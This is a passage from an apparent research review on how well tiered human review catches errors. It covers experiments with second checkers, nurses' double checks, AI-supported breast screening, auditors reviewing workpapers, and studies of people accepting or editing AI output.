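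In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second checkers saw red marks around the letters that the first checker had supposedly found, but a script had placed the marks. They were complete and correct for the first 240 images, but the script marked none of the nine letters in the last 80. Second checkers spent an average of 7.0 seconds on an image, solo searchers 7.6 and first checkers 8.9. Only the difference between first and second checkers was statistically significant. In the last 80 images, second checkers found about as many of the nine letters as solo searchers did (3.1 against 3.2). The large drop in effort found in 2022 did not recur. Cymek suggests that it may depend on having other work to do at the same time, which most managers have.

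Pairs in this experiment found 67 per cent of the letters in the last 80 images, compared with 36 per cent for people alone, but this figure overstates how well the arrangement works. Cymek combined the letters that real first checkers found with those that second checkers found in images without any marks. In a real chain, the second checker would have seen the first one's marks and might have skimmed the rest. Second checkers also uncovered slightly more of each image towards the end. Cymek thinks this was probably because they noticed that their partner had started missing letters. The second reviewer of a written draft gets no such warning when the first overlooks an error.

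Second checkers who saw marks raised an average of 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 3.8 for first checkers and 1.6 for people who checked alone. They seem to have become reluctant to mark anything their partner had not. This does no harm when the task is to decide whether a letter is an E. But in office work, where an error may be a doubtful assumption or a missing caveat, a reviewer with the same reluctance would raise few queries, and the firm might conclude that the drafts were good.

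The participants in the Berlin experiments were strangers of similar skill, whereas a senior who reviews a junior's work outranks the junior and usually knows more. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, tested the reverse case, a junior checking after a senior. Her participants looked for flaws in ultrasound images of a copper component. She expected second checkers to slacken if they believed the first inspector was highly experienced, but they did at least as well as the others. Cymek points out that the first inspector had found only 66 per cent of the flaws, so the second checkers could see that some had been missed.

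Conte and Jacobs's experiment and Bertović's both suggest that second checkers respond more to the quality of the work they see than to the first checker's title. A senior who keeps finding mistakes in a junior's files has a reason to keep looking, so loafing may be weaker in an ordinary review chain than in the Berlin experiments. If AI makes most drafts clean, the senior becomes more like the second checkers who followed a nearly perfect partner. Unlike the participants in these experiments, though, a senior can question the preparer and may lose a client over a missed error.

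### A robot as the first checker

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied people checking after a machine instead of another person. They recruited 44 people to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in images of circuit boards, and analysed the results of 42. One group worked alone. The other saw red marks attributed to Panda, an industrial robot arm they had watched appear to photograph boards. The robot did not inspect the boards, and the experimenters had chosen the marks in advance. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first 240 images and 19 of the 24 in the last 80.

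People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups spent the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area and rated their effort and sense of responsibility equally high. Cymek and colleagues think the robot group kept searching in the same way but took in less of what they saw. If so, an organisation could not tell substantive from nominal review by recording how long a reviewer had a file open or which pages they scrolled through.

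The result is only suggestive, because it depends on five defects and the reported significance (p = 0.029) appears to come from a one-sided test. Something other than teamwork could also explain it. Searchers tend to miss things that they rarely find, which researchers on airport and cancer screening call the low-prevalence effect. People working alone had been finding defects all session, while those in the robot group had gone through 240 images without finding one that the robot had not already marked. The robot group might have missed more even if its members had felt solely responsible.

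Individual feedback should help if reviewers miss errors because they share responsibility. If they miss errors because errors are rare, planting some would keep them used to finding something, as airports do by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans.

Participants had about 90 minutes with the robot and knew that they were in an experiment. Onnasch said in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and Cymek called for tests with skilled workers. Such workers might do better than students because they may know where a machine usually fails. The experiment is only a rough guide to reviewing AI drafts, because the robot marked the places where it had found something, while a language model that drafts a memo produces finished text in which sound and unsound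 sentences look alike.

### Nurses' double checks of medicines

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, often requiring two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. The evidence for this practice is limited. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, which varied considerably in quality. Only three were randomised.

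The most detailed observations come from a children's hospital in Sydney, where researchers shadowed 298 nurses in 2016 while they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The two nurses had to check independently, without telling each other what to expect, and a flow chart set out each nurse's steps. They checked independently for 36 doses, or 1 per cent. For 92.5 per cent, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug. For the remaining 6.5 per cent, the nurses left the check incomplete or did not do it.

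A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts. Where the policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that received one and 71 per 100 doses that did not. (The rates are high because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error.) After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit or a fairly useful one. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

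Optional double checks, used for lower-risk medicines, were associated with fewer errors, with 29 per 100 doses when there was a second check and 37 when there was not. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, and they may have asked when they were unsure. Unlike a compulsory check, a request for help gives the second person a reason to expect a problem. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, so other differences between the two groups of doses could also explain the gap.

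In the hospital's records, nurses would have appeared to follow the rule nearly every time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a documented check is not necessarily an independent or attentive one, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. The problem is worse in office review, because the reviewer normally starts by reading the preparer's conclusion. A nurse can at least read the chart before hearing what is in the syringe, and a senior could look at the unpaid invoices before reading the workpaper on bad debts, but this takes longer, and the AI has usually written the conclusion by then.

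The Sydney nurses made too few independent checks for the researchers to judge whether independence would have helped. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) has since tested this directly in a randomised simulation. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to prepare and give medicines containing planted errors. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order. Single checks caught 66 per cent of the errors and double checks caught 78 per cent, but double checks took about five minutes longer per set. If each nurse had caught 66 per cent independently of the other, the double checks would have caught 89 per cent.

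The table shows this result alongside those from the two Berlin experiments that allow the same calculation. The last column is calculated on the assumption that each partner is as careful as someone working alone and that their misses are independent.

| Task | One person | Two people | Two people if careful and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring automation (share of cases checked) | 78% | 87% | 95% |
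| Searching images, blinded (share of letters found) | 40% | 71% | 64% |
| Checking medicines (share of errors caught) | 66% | 78% | 89% |

In two of the three tasks, adding a second person produced about half of the improvement predicted by multiplying miss rates. The exception was the blinded search for letters, in which the partners had no other work and could not influence each other. A firm that uses this formula to estimate the value of another tier will probably overestimate it, though three such different tasks cannot give a reliable correction factor.

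The average for nurses also hides a sharp difference by experience. Experienced nurses caught 63 per cent of errors with single checks and 83 per cent with double checks. For nurses with less than five years' experience, the figures were 73 and 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. These early-career nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The first checkers in the Berlin study showed no such drop, whether or not the second person saw their verdicts. Perhaps the early-career nurses relied on a colleague they thought more capable, whereas the Berlin checkers had no reason to think their partners were more capable. A junior who passes an AI draft to a senior is in much the same position as these nurses. Their results suggest that adding a senior tier could lower the quality of the first check. If it did, a firm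 that looked only at the senior's corrections would see more of them but not the reason.

*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) sets out a British feasibility study of withdrawing unnecessary double checks of medicines in hospitals. The study alone will not show whether fewer checks are safe, but it examines removing a tier of review, which few organisations consider.

### One reader instead of two in breast screening

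A large Swedish breast screening trial, MASAI, went further and replaced many routine second checks with AI support. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the system, reports in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores.

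*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. The rate of false positives, women called back who turned out not to have cancer, was about the same. Radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings, an average of 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. That figure counts readings rather than hours, so the time saved could be smaller if the remaining readings were harder.

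Screening can detect more cancers without missing fewer, because the extra ones may be tumours that would otherwise have surfaced much later or never. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after screening did not detect them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

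A trial of AI-supported mammography screening showed that it did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, which was what the researchers had set out to show. A press report, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which the trial did not establish. For a hospital short of radiologists, the important result is that it can drop most second readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

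Screening caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers found either at screening or in the next two years, up from 73.8 per cent. Most of this rise in sensitivity came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (those found in the two years after screening). If some of the additional cancers would never have caused illness, the improvement is less valuable than it looks.

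MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it tested ordinary practice on a large scale and followed up to find which errors had got through. It supports giving the second reviewer's time to the riskiest cases, provided that the risk score is good and someone still looks at the rest. It cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks on the images, because scans in the AI group had both. The AI was also an additional checker of images it had not produced, unlike a model that reviews its own draft.

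The trial would be hard to copy in an office. A mammogram is read to answer a yes-or-no question, and a biopsy or two years of waiting will mostly show whether the answer was right. A consultant's market forecast may fail for reasons that no reviewer could have seen, and a weak legal argument may never meet an opponent who tests it. For such work, a firm cannot train or test a risk score on known outcomes as a hospital can, and would probably have to use reviewers' past corrections. The score would then miss the same errors that reviewers miss, so drafts containing them would go to only one reader.

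## Experiments with auditors reviewing subordinates' work

In the standard experiment on audit review, accounting researchers give practising auditors workpapers for an invented client and count how many planted errors each auditor reports. This is much closer to office work than watching a simulated chemical plant, because professionals are reviewing a familiar kind of file. But their reviews don't affect a real client, and the files contain only the errors the researchers thought to plant. Most of the experiments also predate generative AI by a decade or more.

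*The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) distinguishes mechanical errors from conceptual ones. Mechanical errors are wrong calculations or figures copied wrongly from elsewhere in the file, which take little or no judgment to spot. Conceptual errors are procedures that the auditor misapplied or results that they misread, so that they did not do the further work the results called for. In a workpaper on bad debts, adding up the overdue invoices wrongly is a mechanical error, while noticing that customers are paying much later than last year and concluding that the estimate needs no more testing is a conceptual error.

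Gold and colleagues, summing up earlier experiments, report that reviewers rarely found more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified files. The highest rate they mention is 75 per cent, for specialists looking for errors common in their own industry.

### What each rank finds

Ramsay (1994) compared managers with seniors. According to Gold and colleagues, the seniors were better at finding mechanical errors and the managers at finding conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, with staff auditors more accurate than seniors on mechanical errors and less accurate on conceptual ones. Taking the two experiments together, Harding and Trotman conclude that reviewers concentrate more on conceptual matters at each step from staff to senior to manager.

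Managers found fewer wrong figures than junior reviewers did, so greater experience did not make them better at every part of a review. The comparison between ranks does not explain why they missed more. They may be out of practice, or they may assume that checking figures is somebody else's job.

Harding and Trotman then simulated pairs by combining the results of auditors who had reviewed the file separately. A staff auditor and a senior together found more than two seniors or two staff auditors did. This advantage could arise because the two ranks tend to find different types of error. Suppose, as an invented example, that a file contains ten conceptual errors and ten mechanical ones. A senior finds 60 per cent of the conceptual errors and 40 per cent of the mechanical ones, and a staff auditor does the reverse. If their misses are independent within each type of error, two seniors find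 14.8 of the 20 errors on average, two staff auditors also find 14.8, and a mixed pair finds 15.2.

That is a small gain from having two ranks, but it grows if their catch rates differ more. With catch rates of 80 and 20 per cent, a same-rank pair finds 13.2 errors on average and a mixed pair 16.8. The gain also grows if people of the same rank tend to overlook the same errors. In the original example, two seniors who overlook exactly the same errors would together find only ten, as many as one senior alone. A mixed pair is therefore most useful when experience has taught the two ranks to look in different places.

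### Giving each tier its own errors

If seniors are better with figures and managers with judgments, a firm might save time by telling each rank to look only for its own type of error. The auditing literature of the 1990s recommended this. *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997) tested the advice with 35 managers and 39 seniors, who reviewed a realistic set of workpapers. Half looked only for the type of error assigned to their rank, and the other half looked for all errors.

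The combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than the reviews of either rank separately, which supports having a second tier. But specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), summarising their later paper on efficiency in *Research Summary 13*, report that specialised reviews took longer on average and had a higher error rate, among both seniors and managers. The later paper also used 35 managers and 39 seniors, all from one firm, so it probably draws on the same experiment and is weak as independent confirmation.

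Specialising may have done harm because reviewers cannot always tell at first what type of error they are looking at. A manager who ignores the arithmetic may pass over an odd total that would have led them to a faulty assumption. The result could also be explained by the specialised group's unfamiliarity with the task, since surveys at the time suggested that reviewers commonly looked for all types of error. If so, the group might have improved with practice.

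Reviewers of different ranks can thus find different errors without being told to, and telling them to specialise seems to make them worse at finding errors. A firm that has AI check the figures and asks its managers to look only for errors of judgment would be dividing the work in much the same way. Bamber and Ramsay's participants had no machine to do the other part of the review, so the firm might still gain overall. But it should not assume that managers who stop checking figures will get better at spotting bad judgments.

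### Teams that review in sequence

Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, compared real teams of seniors and managers with pairs formed afterwards by combining the results of seniors and managers who had worked individually. This allowed them to measure the effect of a manager knowing that a senior had already reviewed the file, which was absent in the pairs formed afterwards.

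When the auditors worked in their own industry, seniors found more mechanical errors and managers found more conceptual ones. The real teams did not do significantly worse than the combined individuals on conceptual errors, but they found fewer mechanical errors. Perhaps the managers left the figures to the seniors, much as second checkers in the Berlin experiments searched less when a reliable partner had checked first. That may be a sensible use of a manager's time, but any wrong figure the senior misses is then likely to get through.

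The benefits disappeared when the auditors worked outside their own industry. They did not find errors effectively, and real teams did worse than the combined individuals on both types of error. An auditor who knows banks may not recognise an implausible stock valuation at a manufacturer, and adding a second bank specialist will not help much.

This result matters for AI-drafted work because AI makes it easy to write a fluent file about an unfamiliar industry. The effort of writing such a file used to show in how long the preparer took and how often they asked for help. If a firm responds by assigning people to a wider range of industries, both the preparer and the reviewers may work outside their field. Owhoso and colleagues did not test AI drafts, but nothing in their experiment suggests that better-written files would make up for a reviewer's lack of industry knowledge.

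### Knowing who prepared the file

Knowing the preparer can help a reviewer predict where mistakes are likely, but it can also lead the reviewer to trust the preparer too much. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, found some evidence that familiarity helps. They planted errors at two stages of a test based on sampling. Classification errors are wrong decisions about individual sampled items, such as treating an unpaid invoice as paid, and conclusion errors are wrong inferences from the sample to all the items it represents.

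Reviewers who did not know the preparer repeated more of the preparer's work but found no more classification errors than reviewers who did. Reviewers who knew the preparer found more conclusion errors on a complex task, but familiarity made no difference on a routine one.

Other experiments on familiarity have given mixed results. Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio, in *Reviewing the literature on audit teams* (2026), cite Tan and Jamal (2001), who found that managers rated memos by outstanding seniors more highly when they knew who had written them. They also cite Favere-Marchesi (2006), who found that familiarity improved a team's performance when a face-to-face discussion followed the review. Familiarity may help reviewers find errors but mislead them when they grade a memo's quality.

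AI could make a reviewer's familiarity with a subordinate much less useful. A manager who has read a junior's files for two years may know that she is careful with figures but accepts the client's explanations too readily. If she starts using AI for her drafts, some of the mistakes will be the model's rather than hers. Reviewers could get to know the model instead, and if a whole firm uses the same one, they will see its mistakes more often than any one junior's. But the model may change with the next update. None of these experiments shows how well familiarity with a person transfers to familiarity with a model.

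### Warnings about a biased preparer

Frank and Hoffman (2015), in *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, tested whether reviewers make allowance when they know that a preparer has a personal reason to reach a particular conclusion. The participants were 119 managers and senior managers from two Big Four accounting firms, with about nine years' experience on average. Each reviewed a senior's judgment on whether an electronics manufacturer should write down its inventory, that is, record a loss because its stock was worth less than the accounts showed. A competitor had developed a possibly better prototype that would probably sell for about 20 per cent less.

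Some participants read that the senior recommended no write-down, and others that he recommended one of $1.2 million. Neither recommendation fitted the evidence in the workpapers well. Half of each group also learned how the senior felt about the client's controller, the executive in charge of its accounts. In the version with no write-down, the senior had worked with the controller elsewhere and really liked him. In the $1.2 million version, he had found the controller arrogant and unpleasant.

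The table gives the average write-downs that the reviewers recommended, as reported in the American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought*.

| Senior's recommendation | Reviewer not told of the senior's feelings | Reviewer told |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million write-down | $183,103 | $357,333 |

Reviewers who did not know about the senior's feelings stayed close to the evidence, and his recommendation did not significantly influence them. Those who knew moved towards his recommendation, whichever way it went. The gap between the average judgments under the two recommendations was about five times as wide among reviewers who knew. Yet in a supplementary experiment, 38 of 40 experienced auditors said there was at least some chance that such feelings could distort judgment, and 27 put the chance at 50 per cent or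 more.

Frank and Hoffman attribute this to an ironic rebound effect. When people try not to rely on information, part of their attention stays on whether they are relying on it, which keeps it in mind and increases its influence. The reviewers may also have come to share some of the senior's liking or dislike, or they may have treated his dislike as a sign that the client was risky. To make this last explanation less likely, Frank and Hoffman set his dealings with the controller at a different company, and the participants did rate the client's staff as fairly competent.

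The experiment used about 500 words of background and one judgment, far less than a full audit involves, but it casts doubt on the idea that reviewers can simply discount a source they know to be unreliable. Firms often attach a warning to AI drafts saying they may contain mistakes. If the rebound explanation is right, such a general warning could fail or even backfire. If borrowed feelings were the cause, there is less reason to expect this, because a warning about AI conveys no feelings about the client. Frank and Hoffman's data cannot show which explanation is right.

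In either case, a warning that names something to check, such as whether each cited source exists, should be safer than one that leaves the reviewer to decide how much to discount the whole draft. Professor Hoffman similarly suggests that a reviewer who hears about a human preparer's feelings should ask what conclusion the evidence in the workpapers would have supported without those feelings.

### Files written for a particular reviewer

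Preparers also learn what their reviewers care about. Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), in *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, studied experienced seniors and managers in the public sector. These auditors believed that reviewers focused on substantially different things, and they adjusted the presentation and content of their files to suit each reviewer. They were less aware that their own subordinates did the same for them. Review time varied with the reviewer's style, time pressure and the size of the organisation being audited.

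Tailoring a file to its reviewer can help. A manager who always asks about overdue accounts will get a file that answers the question. But a preparer who knows that a manager never opens the supporting schedules can neglect them, and the review will find nothing wrong. Juniors would learn this kind of adjustment from the many notes about style and preference that Kindy and Udeh found in their survey. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, studied how well reviewers find errors when they may expect a preparer to have tailored the file. Citing their work, Gold and colleagues write that detection depends on which matters the preparer emphasises and how sensitive the reviewer is to the tailoring.

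AI should make tailoring much easier. A junior could give a model a manager's past review notes and ask for a draft that would not prompt any of the same objections. The junior need not intend to hide anything, and the draft may well improve as a result. But the manager's usual objections would no longer help distinguish careful work from careless work, because both would already address them. No experiment described here has tested this, and the weak awareness that Fargher and colleagues found gives little reason to think managers would notice.

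### Confidence in the chain

Missed errors would do less harm if reviewers knew how many they missed. Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, found that both staff and senior auditors were overconfident in their judgments about errors in workpapers. Overconfidence did not differ between the ranks or between the two types of error. Being good at finding wrong figures therefore does not seem to make a reviewer better at knowing whether any remain.

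Partners are also overconfident about other people. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners to predict which errors managers and seniors would detect, and compared their predictions with what managers and seniors had actually found in files with planted errors. The partners significantly overestimated their subordinates. Their predictions were more accurate for managers than for seniors, and for mechanical errors than for conceptual ones, but no more accurate for frequent and important errors than for rare and minor ones.

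This is a problem when reviewers in the upper tiers decide how closely to read based on how much they trust the tiers below. A partner who thinks that a manager catches most conceptual errors will skim the parts of the file where those errors are. With AI drafts, the partner also has to estimate the model's error rate, and they probably know less about the model than about their own staff.

Cameran and colleagues report that Harding and Trotman, in a 2009 study, reduced auditors' overconfidence by giving them feedback on their own results or on a group's average results. This fits Cymek's finding that merely expecting individual feedback kept people checking. However, better-calibrated reviewers do not necessarily catch more errors.

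Researchers have few ways to judge the quality of a review outside the laboratory. *Audit Engagement Review* uses mistakes in published audit reports, including typographical errors, as a sign of ineffective review. Such mistakes were more likely when the auditors were under time pressure and less likely for more important clients. Companies whose audit reports contained them were also more likely to have misstated their accounts, judging by later corrections. This is only a correlation, but it links careless review to consequential errors in real companies' accounts, which an experiment with an invented client cannot do. The measure may become less useful, because a firm that has AI proofread its reports will remove typographical errors whether or not anyone has reviewed the audit properly.

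### Mixed ranks and AI drafts

The case for a second tier of review by a different rank depends on the two ranks catching different errors. Cameran and colleagues expect technology to reduce or even minimise mechanical errors, which could make review by the lower ranks less relevant and detecting conceptual errors more important. Their forecast covers data analytics and machine learning in general. They reviewed 79 papers from the period up to 2023, and only seven were about technology.

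If the forecast is right, the best pair of reviewers could change. In the invented file, a senior finds 60 per cent of conceptual errors and 40 per cent of mechanical ones. If AI removed nine of the file's ten mechanical errors, two seniors would find 9.0 of the remaining 11 errors and a mixed pair would find 8.4. In this example, two seniors do better whenever conceptual errors outnumber mechanical ones by more than three to two. But this assumes that the two seniors miss different errors. If they miss the same ones, they find only 6.4, and the mixed pair is again the better choice.

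Generative AI also produces errors that do not fit neatly into either type. An invented source resembles a mechanical error because anyone can confirm that it does not exist. But the reviewers in these experiments could find mechanical errors by comparing parts of the file, whereas catching an invented source requires looking outside it. Juniors trained to check figures and managers focused on judgment may both fail to do this.

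Junior reviewers' advantage with figures may depend on having done the work themselves. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, studied the transfer of basic audit tasks to remote service centres, a change that resembles AI drafting. She had some participants prepare an audit test and others review one, then gave everyone a similar file to review. Those who had prepared a test found more of the planted mechanical errors. Participants also performed better with a high-ranking auditor in the room, especially if they had prepared the test. They were accounting students standing in for staff auditors, and they did one short task, so the experiment cannot show what years of preparing files contribute. But it suggests that a junior who has only ever reviewed AI drafts might lack part of the skill that makes a mixed pair useful.

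Face-to-face review may become more useful when AI has drafted the file, because a few questions could reveal whether the preparer understands it. Cameran and colleagues describe research in which preparers who expected a face-to-face review made better judgments and felt more accountable than those who expected an electronic one, but worked less efficiently. Cameran and colleagues think that growing familiarity with technology may weaken this advantage. They do not consider the case where the preparer did not write the file, in which expecting questions gives the preparer a reason to read it.

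Preparers can also catch errors after the last review, when they go back to a file to answer a question or tidy it for storage. Gold and colleagues argue that auditors' detailed knowledge of their own work lets them notice mistakes that reviewers have missed. They studied whether auditors would report such mistakes. More than 190 auditors from six firms in Germany imagined finding, before the client had released its accounts, an error that pointed to a material misstatement. They were more willing to report it if their office treated errors as something to learn from than if it blamed people for them. They were also more willing to report their own error than a colleague's, but only in the office that blamed people. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

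An auditor who let AI write the file has less of the knowledge needed to spot such an error. If they find one anyway, they might be more willing to report it because the model made it, or less willing because it shows that they did not read the draft before submitting it for review.

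## Experiments on checking AI output

The audit experiments tested how people review each other's work, while newer experiments test what people do with answers and drafts from AI. Most of the newer experiments study one person at a time, so they are most useful for understanding the first step in a review chain, where a preparer decides whether to accept the AI's output.

### Following wrong answers

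Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe three experiments at the Wharton School in which 1,372 people answered puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot while answering seven such puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore or overrule it.

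In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. They followed its advice 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

The 80 per cent figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because many participants would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 46 per cent of the questions right, while people with one got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was not. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, access to it raised average accuracy to about 51 per cent. Following its advice was a reasonable way to score well on these puzzles, but a preparer in a review chain needs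 to catch the chatbot's mistakes, which people cannot do by following its advice.

Participants with a chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without one. Those who got more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. This gives reason to doubt Garicano's assumption that workers know when they are stuck.

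The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for people with no time limit. The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice, and both groups did so about three-quarters of the time. But when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one only 6 per cent of the time. A hurried reviewer may therefore sense that something is wrong with a draft but not have time to correct it.

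### Paying people to be right

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. The first two rows of the table cover only questions on which participants consulted the chatbot.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
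| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, without making them distrust good advice, but people still followed most of the wrong answers. They also improved at least as much on the question they answered without the chatbot, which suggests that they were thinking harder in general and not just checking the AI more closely. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong one lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback and by 19 with them. This difference is uncertain because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong chatbot.

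Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so nobody can tell which helped. This matters to firms, which can reward accuracy much more easily than they can tell people within seconds whether they were right. Cymek's participants checked more when they merely expected individual feedback at the end, but Shaw and Nave's feedback also showed people, question by question, that the chatbot made mistakes.

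### How far puzzles resemble professional review

The participants were roughly in the position of a junior who asks AI a question and decides whether to use the answer. A senior who reviews the draft can question the junior, open the source documents and draw on years of experience. The senior's name is also on the result, and Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the influences that others should test. They note that they used one type of reasoning task in a single session, so the experiments cannot show whether people learn, over months, where a particular AI goes wrong.

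The puzzles were an especially hard test because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people find most natural. Professionals may more easily notice an AI error that conflicts with what they know. Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were also less likely to follow the wrong answers, which is another reason to expect trained reviewers to do better. But each puzzle was short and had one definite answer, whereas an auditor checking a bad-debt estimate must look for an unknown number of errors in a long file. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not show how often a senior would approve a faulty memo. It is still good evidence that people who are free to check an AI's answer often do not, even when checking takes only a minute of thought.

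Auditors may also trust AI too little. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, cite research by Commerford and colleagues (2022) in which auditors relied less on contradictory evidence from an AI system than on the same evidence from a human specialist. Dismissing a correct warning from AI lets an error through, as accepting a wrong answer does.

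Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether using AI for one task makes auditors worse at the next. Auditors, junior in the first experiment and more senior in the second, would either work on an estimate of loan losses themselves or prompt AI to do it. Holmstrom and Peters predict that those who use AI will feel less personally motivated and, as a result, show poorer judgment on a later task. In the second experiment, some auditors would first rank reasons for finding their work rewarding, to see whether this reduces the harm. The proposal contains no results. If the prediction is right, a firm could check every AI draft carefully and still miss part of the harm, because that part would appear in work done without AI.

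### Editing a draft

A reviewer can also change a draft instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how much people changed research paper abstracts. Their 297 editors had a background in computer science, and each edited three abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some received the published abstracts, while others received versions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract from their three. The editing page recorded every keystroke and blocked copying, which made it harder for editors to get help from AI.

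Hazra and colleagues measured editing by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

| Abstract written by | Editor knew the source | Average edit distance | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| People | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who did not know the source changed AI abstracts about a fifth less than human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts slightly more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68), and they generally made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. This gives some support to Bara's untested claim that polished AI text gets less scrutiny. But the experimenters had not planted any errors, so the AI abstracts may have needed less editing. Reviewers accepted the edited versions at similar rates whether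 a human or AI had written the originals.

Editors with doctorates, by contrast, changed AI abstracts more than human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced academic writers notice the peculiarities of AI prose, while less experienced ones mistake its fluency for quality. People with doctorates may also have stronger preferences about style. If the same pattern holds in offices, juniors will pass on fluent AI drafts nearly unchanged and seniors will rewrite them. Heavy edits would then show that the senior disliked the prose, but not that anyone had checked the facts.

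Editors changed an abstract slightly less when they were told that AI had written it, though this difference could be chance. Reviewers accepted more of these abstracts (77.3 per cent compared with 70.6), perhaps because the editors had chosen their changes better, but this difference could also be chance. Editors made significantly fewer changes when they knew that a person had written the abstract. A firm that labels its AI drafts should therefore not assume that the label alone will make people work harder on them.

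### Feeling responsible for the result

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people were more willing to accept blame when their partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. This is relevant to checking because people might check AI less carefully if they can blame it when something goes wrong. The paper reports four studies with about 1,800 people, all recruited online. In the first, participants imagined processing bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague. After reading that an internal audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, they rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

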